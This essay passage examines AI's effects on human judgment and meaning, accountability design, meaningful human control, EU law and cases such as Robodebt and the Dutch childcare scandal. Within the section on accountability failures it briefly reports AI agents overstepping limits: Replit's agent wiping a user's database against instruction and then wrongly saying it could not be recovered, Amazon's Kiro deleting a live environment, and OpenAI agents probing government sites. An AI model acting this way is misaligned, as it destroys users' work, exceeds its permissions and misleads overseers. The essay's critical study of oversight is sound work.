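*Being Human in 2035* (2025), by Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie of Elon University, comes closer to measuring the two losses separately. They surveyed about 300 technology experts on how growing use of AI would change twelve human traits and abilities by 2035. For nine of the twelve, more experts expected harm than improvement. The nine included people's sense of agency and their sense of identity and purpose, so these experts were pessimistic about both judgment and meaning.

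Decision-making and problem-solving was one of the three exceptions, along with creativity and the capacity to learn. This seems to count against the view that the loss of judgment is the greater danger, but the same experts expected AI to harm moral judgment and people's willingness to think deeply about complex ideas. They may have meant that people will make better decisions with AI's help while doing less of the thinking themselves, which would fit Shaw and Nave's results.

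The experts were not a random sample, and people who agree to write about the future of humanity may have unusually strong views about it. Their answers are more useful for showing which losses experts think can happen separately than for estimating how many experts hold each view.

### What the public expects

Pollsters rarely ask the public about meaning directly. In October 2023, Elon University polled 1,021 American adults, and only 17 per cent expected AI to affect the quality of daily life more positively than negatively. According to the university's summary, people were especially concerned about privacy, jobs, their relationships with others and basic human rights, but more hopeful about everyday work and access to accurate information. People who worry about jobs might fear losing meaning, or they might just as easily fear losing income.

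In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults more relevant questions for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent expected it to make them better at it. Those who expected AI to make people worse at making difficult decisions outnumbered those who expected it to make them better by about two to one. So Americans, unlike the experts in *Being Human in 2035*, were pessimistic about decision-making too.

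Pew also asked people who considered AI's risks high to explain why in their own words. About a quarter said that AI would weaken human skills and connections, which was the most common kind of answer. Because no researcher suggested these answers, they are the best sign that ordinary people share the concerns of the philosophers in this debate. But Pew's category again combines two different losses. It would include both a parent's fear that his children will never learn to think for themselves and a person's fear that her friends will prefer chatbots to her.

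### Why a ranking cannot settle the question

A survey's results can depend heavily on the period it covers. An expert might think Bostrom's deep redundancy has no chance of happening by 2030 but an even chance by 2100, and that it is the worst thing that could happen to people who are still alive. She should still leave it off her list if she is asked about the next five years. Loss of judgment tends to rank higher over a short period because officials already accept recommendations they haven't checked.

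Most of these surveys also don't define what makes a danger important. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents might have found a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The Delphi study does separate likelihood from severity, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask which countermeasures would work or how much they would cost, so the results can't show which danger people should work on first.

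AI experts know more than most people about how soon software could process every benefit claim in a country, but the researchers who lived among the unemployed of Marienthal probably knew more than they do about whether the benefit officers it replaced would find other sources of meaning. Only about 10 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans.

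The public has no special ability to forecast technology either, but its opinions may count for more on questions about meaning. If subjectivists are right that meaning depends on a person's own attitudes, then what people care about partly determines whether they will lose meaning. Even so, people can be wrong about how they will feel. A worker may dread retirement and then enjoy it. If Wolf or the objectivists are right, no poll could settle whether people's lives still had meaning.

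## How accountability is designed into decisions and where it fails

The experts in the Delphi study gave AI companies and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm, but that doesn't give the applicant who was in hospital a way to make either of them answer to him. Accountability design tries to solve this problem by building systems and institutions so that an identifiable person or body has the knowledge, power and duty to answer for each important decision.

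*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) lists similar requirements. People who answer for a decision need to understand it well enough for their role, see the evidence, have the authority to decide and get a chance to respond. But an organisation that neglects a duty to find out how its software works can still be responsible for the results.

### Six methods

| Method | The failure it should prevent | How it can go wrong |
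|---|---|---|
| Named decision owner | Everyone involved can point to someone else | The owner has no power to change anything |
| Required human decision | A machine settles a case that needed an exception | The person approves whatever appears on the screen |
| Reasons and records | Nobody can find out how a decision came about | Staff invent the reasons afterwards |
| Right to contest | A mistake stands because nobody heard from the person it affected | People don't know they can appeal, or can't afford to |
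| Independent audit | Nobody notices a pattern that single cases don't reveal | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Liability | An organisation saves money by being careless with other people | Payment comes years late, or the law doesn't cover the loss |

Each method depends on some of the others. If the applicant appeals, he can't argue against the refusal without knowing the reasons for it. The tribunal can't check those reasons without a record of what the system recommended and what the officer saw. If he wins, he gets his money, but the system will refuse the next person who was in hospital unless somebody is responsible for changing it. An audit may also find people who never appealed. An officer who sees two hospital cases a year might not notice a pattern, but an auditor who can search every file might find 400.

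Records are more trustworthy if the system produces them as it works. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives an example from 2025, when Replit's AI coding agent wiped a user's database despite an instruction not to touch it. When the user asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him he couldn't. A log of the agent's commands would have been better evidence than its explanation. People's later accounts can be unreliable too. An officer who has to justify a refusal from last March may look up the policy and give the reason she should have had.

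Liability has worked in at least one simple case. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that he had a clear loss with a single cause, and a tribunal that could hear his claim. Someone who loses a job offer because three companies' systems each misread part of her application may have none of these advantages.

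### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than a soldier pressing a button. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a theory that sets two conditions for such control and also applies to cars, hospitals and offices.

The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Past correct results aren't enough, because the system must also respond properly if the relevant facts change. For example, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies seemed to work perfectly, but it was only detecting snow. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

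A benefits system that refuses late applicants might have the same fault. The rule seems sensible as long as most people who miss the deadline have no good excuse, but it fails when someone was in hospital. The software itself doesn't have to understand illness, because the condition applies to the people and machines together. An office could meet the condition by sending any late claim with a hospital letter to an officer who has time to read it. Designers can also change the surroundings. If self-driving cars can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give the cars a separate lane.

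The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the benefits system's programmers know that it can't recognise hospital stays but assume the officers will catch those cases. The officers accept responsibility for refusals but think the system has already checked for good excuses. So nobody meets both parts of the condition.

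On this theory, control doesn't require a person to approve each action. A manager who has studied the system, tested it on unusual claims and limited what it may decide could have more control than an officer who clicks through 200 recommendations a day. But control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control and deserves the blame.

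The theory does not specify whose reasons a system should respond to. In a benefits system, a finance minister may want fewer payments, while claimants want fewer wrongful refusals. They can agree that the system needs meaningful human control and still disagree about whether it has that control, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant.

In the preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, independent researcher Walton (2026) objects that someone can be in control without having judged anything important. He imagines a recruiter who receives a ranked list of applicants from a system that predicts "high performers". She can change the ranking, and the firm knows that she approved it. But the system learned what a high performer is from the firm's old hiring records, and nobody asked whether those records were a good guide to merit. Walton thinks someone should make, and be answerable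 for, decisions about five things: the system's purpose, the standards its results must meet, how to check them, whether to act on them, and the final form of the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that a firm fails their second condition if nobody there has examined what "high performer" means, because then nobody properly understands the system. Walton's list is still useful because it draws attention to choices the firm made long before the recruiter saw any applicants. She can't reconsider the definition of merit for every applicant, so the firm has to settle it openly and reopen it when she reports that good candidates keep appearing at the bottom of the ranking.

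### Designs that protect skill

Overseers need skill as well as authority, so *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) suggests ways to stop AI from weakening the skills and values of the people it advises.

They first want systems to warn users when the advice may be wrong. Software can often detect that a case is unlike the ones it learned from, which is a reason to look more carefully. It can also point out facts its calculation leaves out. NarxCare, an American system, estimates how likely it is that a patient who asks for opioid painkillers is addicted to them. It counts every painkiller the patient has bought, including those for a sick dog. A note that a vet had prescribed some of them would help the doctor discount the score.

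A more ambitious proposal is to give people and machines separate tasks, because people pay little attention when all they do is wait for rare mistakes. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent worse when a language model drafted their report than when they drafted it themselves. Other arrangements keep the person working, such as a car that nudges the pedal and steering wheel towards the best speed and direction while the driver drives. In one trial of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system each read the scans without seeing the other's result, and the clinic followed up if either flagged a possible cancer. The radiologist got as much practice as before, and the clinic found more cancers with less work.

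When people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. They also recommend "positive friction", which means making a system slightly harder to use so that people stop to think about what they value. Otherwise, a doctor or loan officer might gradually adopt the priorities built into the software without noticing.

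A benefits office could do some of this with little extra work. The officer could write down her own decision on every twentieth file before seeing the recommendation. This would keep her in practice, and her manager could compare her decisions with the recommendations to learn where each tends to go wrong.

Buijsman and colleagues accept that researchers have not yet shown that these warnings, training and friction work. In a follow-up article, *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) conclude that the role people give an AI system remains crucial even when it tells them how uncertain it is. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) raises the further problem that prompting people to think for themselves may help beginners but annoy experts who already do. A system could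 adapt its prompts to each user's ability, but it would then be assessing professionals and deciding how they should develop, which could reduce their autonomy in another way.

Skill also makes no difference if people are afraid to use it. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk losing their licences or being prosecuted. A doctor may see that a score is wrong because it counts drugs prescribed for the patient's dog, and still decide that overriding it is too dangerous.

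### What the law requires

The law already includes several of the six methods, most explicitly in the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, decisions that other laws authorise and people who explicitly consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

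The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation might escape the rule by having someone click to confirm each result. The EU's highest court narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after seeing her score. SCHUFA said it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A court might reason similarly about a benefits office whose staff almost always follow the software, but it would first have to decide how much reliance is too much.

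The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who can get benefits. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, override their results and stop them. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.
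- Article 26 requires organisations that use them to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.
- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously harm them, and of the main elements of the decision.

All three could help the applicant who was in hospital, but not yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as benefits, credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it will probably help little in practice before then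 either.

Even when these duties apply, they do not guarantee that anyone exercises judgment. Article 26 comes closest because it requires that overseers have support, which an officer with 30 seconds per file arguably lacks. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and a person can know about a bias without overcoming it.

The EU's liability rules are narrower. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive. A new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the maker was negligent. A family that loses its home because an agency wrongly stopped its benefits has suffered neither injury nor property damage as the directive defines them.

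American policymakers also rely heavily on human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says it is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, in both federal policy and new state laws. California's 2026 law against firing workers by AI alone follows a similar idea. A law like this protects workers only if a manager has to do more than confirm the machine's choice. If a warehouse system lists the ten slowest workers and a manager dismisses all ten without asking why they were slow, the workers are hardly better off than if the system had fired them itself.

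### Three failures

Accountability failed in different ways in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and a 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents. For each, it helps to ask who knew about the problem, who could have stopped it, and who answered for it.

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic and no AI. The government divided the income a person had reported for the tax year evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had told the benefits agency. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she correctly claimed benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system treated her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it while on benefits. She then had to prove that she hadn't, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

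Staff used to investigate such discrepancies before demanding money, and the scheme removed most of that work. But putting an officer back at the end to check the calculation would have achieved little, because the calculation correctly applied an unlawful method.

Lawyers in the responsible department advised as early as 2014 that the method would probably need new legislation. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against it, but the government continued the scheme and did not challenge the rulings in the tribunal's higher division, which publishes its decisions. People could therefore win their own appeals without changing anything for others. The power to stop the scheme lay with ministers and senior officials, not with the staff who took calls from distressed recipients.

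People did eventually answer for Robodebt, but only after the government had pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts. In November 2019, the government conceded in a court case that one woman's debt was unlawful. It later agreed to repay or cancel the debts and to pay compensation. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, published its findings in 2023, a year after the government that ran the scheme had lost an election. In 2024, the public service regulator found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct.

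The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding back a whole year's childcare benefits because of a small mistake such as a missing signature. From 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch citizenship raised a person's score, and that staff were not told why the model had picked a file.

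Unlike much of Robodebt, this system had a human reviewer, but other people had the information she needed. The model's makers knew which facts raised the score, and the parents knew why a form was incomplete. The reviewer worked in an organisation that was looking for fraud, and she had to guess what was wrong with a file that the system had marked as suspicious.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The right to appeal was of little use to parents either, because until 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the agency's harsh rule that they must repay everything.

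In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned the next month, an example of the hierarchical accountability that Bovens describes. An election was only two months away, however, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government too. By resigning, the cabinet publicly accepted responsibility, but this did not explain to parents why the authority had suspected them. Many were still waiting for full compensation years later.

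An AI agent takes actions instead of recommending them, so a reviewer may have nothing to approve. In 2026 an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed government websites over the summer, and that it paused training of its latest models within hours.

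OpenAI fairly clearly had the power to act, since it could stop its own agents, but it is less clear that anyone has been held accountable in Bovens's sense. The company told the public what had happened, which is better than silence, but it chose its own penalty, a pause, and has not yet faced a court or regulator that could impose a different one. The pause came after the summer's incidents, so it could prevent only later ones.

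Medsker and Virmani describe a similar problem at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a fault in a live service, but it reportedly deleted the service's whole environment to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because an engineer had broader permissions than he should have had. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but it had not extended that rule to agents. It had a point about the permissions, but it was also responsible for deciding which rules its agent had to follow.

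Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, argues that investigations after the event cannot govern systems that make thousands of decisions faster than anyone can follow. An executive who approves the overall goal then has authority in name only. Rohde wants continuous oversight while a system runs, and promotes a concept of his own for it. Part of the problem has a simpler solution. Medsker and Virmani recommend that a company give an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent whose account lacks permission to delete a database can't delete one through that account, no matter how fast it works. Someone still has to answer for the choice of permissions, but she can make that choice calmly, before the agent starts work.

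### Green's review of human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He found that nearly all of them assumed people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most research suggested that people can't do so reliably.

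He thought this led to a second flaw, which was that the safeguard could make a harmful system easier to introduce. A government could use a poor or unfair algorithm and reassure the public that a person made the final decision. When something went wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software could blame the front-line official.

Green wants governments to move the main oversight of algorithms from individual officials to institutions, rather than let algorithms decide alone or never use them. This oversight would have two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then get a chance to review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

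Robodebt suggests why the first stage might help. The agency would have had to explain in writing why it was lawful to average a year's income, and the lawyers' advice of 2014 would have been hard to ignore. But the proposal depends on the reviewers being independent and the agency telling them the truth. The Dutch parliament admitted that it had helped create the harsh rules, so democratic approval may not protect people whom most voters already suspect of cheating.

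Later research is more mixed than Green's review. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. But in a randomised trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve a judge's bail decisions, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. This fits the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people added most when they were better at the task than the machine.

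### Testing whether a reviewer helps

An agency that wanted to meet Green's first requirement could begin by counting mistakes. Suppose a benefits system decides 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong. An officer reviews every case and corrects 60 of the mistakes, but she also overturns 97 correct decisions. That leaves 300 − 60 + 97 = 337 errors, 37 more than without her review. To offset the 97 errors she introduced, she would have to correct 97 of the original 300, or about 32 per cent.

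She overturns only 1 per cent of the 9,700 correct decisions, which isn't especially careless, but there are so many of them that even this low rate adds 97 errors. If *e* is the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors she corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions she overturns, her review reduces errors only when *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). The table shows what happens as the system improves, if *f* stays at 1 per cent.

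| System's errors in 10,000 cases | Correct decisions she overturns | Share of errors she must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| 300 | 97 | 32% |
| 100 | 99 | 99% |

If a system made only 50 errors, she would introduce more errors than she removed even if she corrected all 50, so accuracy alone wouldn't justify her review.

One reason her review could still be worthwhile is that some mistakes matter more than others. If the 60 errors she corrects are wrongful refusals and the 97 she introduces are payments to people who don't qualify, the review does more good than harm as long as a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. If it is ten times as bad, she prevents 600 units of harm and causes 97. But if she mostly turns valid claims into refusals, counting errors equally makes her review look better than it is.

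The office could also send her fewer files. Suppose that warnings and appeals pick out 500 cases, which include 150 of the system's 300 errors. If she corrects 20 per cent of those errors and overturns 1 per cent of the correct decisions, as before, she fixes 30 mistakes and makes 3 or 4. The total number of errors falls to about 274 because mistakes are common in the files she now reviews, even though her skill is unchanged. She also has 20 times as long for each file, so she would probably do better.

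Her corrections may do more good by improving the system than by fixing individual cases. If 40 of the 60 mistakes concern people who were in hospital, the office can change how the system treats late claims and prevent similar mistakes that she would miss. This works only if someone reads her corrections and has the power to change the system. An applicant may also want a person to consider his case for its own sake, as Susienka argues, and may accept a slightly higher risk of error in return.

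None of these reasons applies to an officer who has a few seconds per file, can't see the evidence, gets a warning from her manager when she disagrees too often and never learns what happened to the people she refused. Her review then mainly benefits the people above her, who can say that a human checked every case. Medsker and Virmani describe such required reviews as liability shields. These reviews also put the officer in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

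Her employer can test for this by placing some recommendations it knows to be wrong among her files each month and counting how many she rejects. It would have to keep the wrong recommendations from reaching real applicants, and it should tell her in advance that it runs these tests. It could also check whether anyone changed the system after her last ten corrections. If she almost never rejects a wrong recommendation, and nobody has read her corrections, the office should redesign her job or stop telling applicants that a person decided their case.

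## Whether accountability design should come first

Giving the benefits officer a job in which she can use her own judgment would cost money and take up the attention of managers and ministers. A government could spend the same money and attention on schools, shorter working hours or help for people who have lost their jobs. Putting accountability design first means giving it those resources when there isn't enough for everything. Someone could accept that priority and still think a loss of meaning would be the worse disaster.

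### The case for starting with accountability

One argument for this order, reconstructed from cases such as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is that the harm is already happening. In those cases, people spent years fighting automated decisions that nobody would properly answer for. Most of the loss of meaning that Bostrom describes would come much later, if at all. The economist Rodrik makes a related point about judgment in *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, where he argues that public debate concentrates on lost jobs when the displacement of human thought is an even greater risk. He regards choosing research questions as his own task, but the AI tools he uses already suggest what he might study next.

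Teachers and Go players already report losing meaning too, so the two dangers are closer in time than this argument implies. But nobody has counted those losses, whereas the Australian government could count the people it pursued for debts.

A second argument, also a reconstruction, is that institutions can improve accountability, for example through a legal right to appeal, but no law can make people find meaning in their lives. One Percent Rule's newsletter article *Intelligence Without Governance* supports the point about accountability. It points out that AI can draft a mortgage decision but will not explain itself to the customer if the decision was wrong, so firms need to settle in plain language who is accountable for what.

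The contrast is too sharp, because a law can't make an officer think about a file either. It can limit how many files she gets in a day, just as it can shorten the working week or fund a library. In both cases the law provides conditions that people might not use. The villagers of Marienthal, for example, borrowed fewer books after the library stopped charging. The difference is that a government can more easily check its results on accountability. It can count how many refusals a tribunal overturned, but would struggle to find out whether a library had given anyone a purpose.

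The third argument is that people who still make the decisions can correct a loss of meaning later. An essay from the research organisation Forethought comes close to this. It recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which people can steer towards good futures they cannot yet describe. One version is a "long reflection", in which a world safe from calamity takes time to debate what a good life is. Utopians, by contrast, try to work out the ideal society first. Applying this to accountability is a further step, but a natural one. If citizens can still question and change their institutions, they can discover in 2045 that their lives have become empty and do something about it.

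Finally, people may find it hard to regain authority once they have lost it. Rohde argues that new jobs will not restore it. Suppose a company lets AI choose its suppliers and plan its deliveries. It may hire people to train the system, monitor it and handle exceptions, but they will be serving a system that has already made the decisions. He also thinks complex systems usually fail gradually, as many small changes, each defensible on its own, leave less room for correction. Rodrik adds that when AI thinks for us, we have less incentive to learn to think. He cites a mathematical model by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues at MIT in which this reliance can have catastrophic results, though a model cannot show that such a decline has begun.

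People do sometimes take authority back. Australia abandoned Robodebt's method within a few years because the country still had courts, lawyers and former recipients who could show what was wrong with it. The argument is strongest where people would lose that knowledge along with the authority.

### Correcting a loss of meaning later

Some invented numbers can test the third argument. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that people lose much of the meaning in their lives. If that happens, they restore it with a chance of 0.7 if they have kept control of their institutions, and 0.2 if they haven't. The chance that they keep control is 0.5. The chance of a loss that nobody repairs is then

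0.6 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33.

A government can either raise the chance of keeping control to 0.6 or cut the chance of losing meaning to 0.5. The second row of the table repeats the calculation, assuming that people restore meaning if and only if they have control.

| Chance of restoring meaning | Chance of unrepaired loss if the government does nothing | If it raises the chance of control to 0.6 | If it cuts the chance of loss to 0.5 |
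|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 with control, 0.2 without | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| 1 with control, 0 without | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Preventing the loss does more good under the first set of assumptions, while protecting control does slightly more under the second. So the third argument works only if control would help people enormously in restoring meaning.

Let *m* be the chance of losing meaning, *c* the chance of keeping control, *r* the chance of restoring meaning with control, and *s* the chance of restoring it without control. A small increase in *c* does more good than an equal cut in *m* only when (*m* + *c*)(*r* − *s*) is greater than 1 − *s*. With the other values from the first row, *r* would have to be above about 0.93 to meet this condition.

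That seems too optimistic. Voters may agree that their lives are empty and have full power to act, but still not know how to give people a purpose. Frey's worry about screens and artificial companions is about people who already decide how to spend their own evenings.

The calculation assumes that both improvements cost the same. If the money that cuts the chance of loss to 0.5 could instead raise the chance of control to 0.7, the result would be 0.27, slightly better than 0.275. Nobody knows the real costs, though officials have far more experience setting up tribunals than preventing a loss of meaning.

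The initial 0.6 is also open to dispute. In Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen predicts that people will have so much meaning in their lives that it exhausts them. He expects that many jobs will still need humans, though total leisure will probably rise, and says that AI has made him work much harder. But people can be busy without finding meaning, and an economist invited to speak at AI companies may not be typical. Even if he is right that the loss is unlikely, and the chance were only 0.2, the order of the figures in the table wouldn't change. Each would be a third as large, assuming every measure still had the same proportional effect.

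However, accountability has benefits that these figures leave out and that don't depend on how likely a loss of meaning is. The applicant who was in hospital gets his money whether or not anyone later loses a sense of purpose. Officials who still use their judgment may also notice an abuse of power or a dangerous fault in an AI system. The less likely a loss of meaning is, the more these benefits should count in deciding what to do first.

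On the other side, the calculation also leaves out the years people spend without meaning before they regain it. It treats meaning regained after thirty years as if it had never been lost, even though someone could have spent those years feeling useless. If restoration is slow, prevention is worth more than the table suggests.

### When oversight protects the system

Opponents of this priority can point out that governments may spend the money on oversight that does no good. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. They think the phrase increasingly suggests safety that current decision systems don't provide. Green argues that such safeguards can make bad systems look legitimate, and that oversight policies require staff both to follow rules and to use their discretion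 without acknowledging that the two can conflict.

The best reply is that accountability design does not have to mean a person at the end of every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three arrangements:

- A person *in* the loop approves each decision. This gives the most control but is slow, and she tends to approve everything when there are too many cases.
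- A person *on* the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, but her attention fades.
- A person *over* the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results, which works for any number of cases but may reveal harm to individuals only late.

It recommends combining them according to what is at stake. In a benefits office, a senior official could approve the system and answer for its overall results, a small team could watch for strange patterns, and the officer could decide large claims and claims from vulnerable people. It also recommends that staff give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the software, because a busy officer has a good reason to agree if only disagreement requires a paragraph of explanation.

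This reply succeeds only if governments pay for the better arrangement. A minister who hears that accountability comes first may simply add a button for the officer to click. Priority should go to oversight that has passed a test, such as catching planted errors.

Oversight also slows useful automation, and the delay can hurt the people oversight is meant to protect. If the officer and her colleagues spend 15 minutes on each of 10,000 claims, they need 2,500 hours, and someone may fall behind on rent while waiting. Reviewing only the 500 most doubtful claims would take 125 hours. The office could let the software pay clear claims at once and require a person only before a refusal. That would remove most of the delay for people who qualify, although wrong payments can also cause harm if the office later demands the money back, as happened to Dutch parents.

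Another objection is that this arrangement keeps the officer in her post without making the post worthwhile. Nyholm feared that machines would take the meaningful activities and leave people the rest, which seems to include checking software all day. The objection is correct, as the example of the bored planning official suggests, but it does not show that accountability should wait, because applicants need somebody to answer to them even if that person finds the work dull.

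### Competition and more capable AI

Accountability may also not last. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with close human oversight to lose business to firms without it. Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief* similarly argues that AI's immediate benefits are so attractive that people will need deliberate limits to protect their abilities. A law that binds every firm in a market can remove the advantage of cutting oversight within that market, but it does less to protect those firms from foreign competitors who follow no such law.

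More capable AI poses a harder problem. The economist writing in Social Europe used to believe that AI would carry out tasks while people supplied the judgment and imagination. He then asked a chatbot to imagine a national shortage of home care workers and prepare options for the American president. It produced a memo covering federal grants, pay and a visa programme, with costs, and added a political strategy he hadn't asked for.

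A defender of accountability can answer that leaders have always relied on advisers who know more than they do. A president who can't check an epidemiologist's model can still question her, ask another epidemiologist, and face the voters afterwards. But these checks work partly because human experts make different mistakes and have different interests. If every adviser used the same AI model, a second opinion would add little. And if the AI were as far ahead of the president as an adult is of a small child, he might not know what to ask.

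So this reply is persuasive for AI that is somewhat better than its overseers, but much less so for AI that is vastly better. People therefore have a reason to build accountability now, while they can still check a good deal of what AI does. But they also have less reason to hope that they can correct a loss of meaning later. In the calculation, raising the chance of control from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth nothing if people lose that control again before they notice that their lives have gone wrong.

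### Choices that cannot wait

Putting accountability first could also mean neglecting choices about work, schooling and leisure until it is too late to make them well. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a post that "even if we solve these hard technical challenges", other questions will remain, including what meaning and purpose will be (quoted in Reece, 2026). He does not say that those questions should wait, though readers could easily take him to mean that. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, Cave (2026) argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want.

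Some of these urgent decisions are about schooling. A child who started school at five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039. If her teachers prepare her only for jobs that machines end up doing, she can't relive her childhood to learn to play the cello, run a club or enjoy a difficult book. Adults can learn these things too, but people who never acquired the habit may not want to. Meaning, like authority, can therefore be hard to recover, which weakens the fourth argument for putting accountability first.

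The best reply to the view that accountability design should come first is that an education ministry doesn't have to wait for a benefits office to redesign its appeals process. Different people do the two jobs, so most of the work can happen at the same time. Priority matters only where both need the same limited resources, such as parliamentary time or money. Accountability would also help with schooling, because somebody should have to explain to parents what they now think school is for, but that doesn't justify delaying decisions about schooling.

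### What the largest companies acknowledge

If companies were already dealing with one of these dangers, governments could concentrate on the other. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample consisted of the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They checked whether each company acknowledged any of the 24 risks they had also put to experts in their Delphi study.

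| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies | Estimated share of the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (the most common) | 41% | 18.5% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Lack of transparency | 19% | 7.3% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

About a third of the 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62 per cent of the 1,000 largest, acknowledged no AI risk at all.

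Devaluation of creativity is far ahead of loss of agency, but this is weak evidence that companies worry more about meaning than about judgment. The search terms for devaluation of creativity were mostly about copyright and ownership, and so are most of the statements that Saeri and colleagues quote. Disney, for example, warned that the law might not protect works made with AI. A film company can worry about who owns a script without worrying whether its writers still find their work meaningful.

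Only technology, media and telecoms companies acknowledged the risk of losing human agency. IBM warned that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically and make their own choices. None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial firms among the 100 largest companies mentioned this risk, although such firms decide who gets a loan or an insurance payment. Palantir addressed overreliance, observing that people who supervise self-driving vehicles can make an emergency worse because they can't be ready to act after a long time doing nothing.

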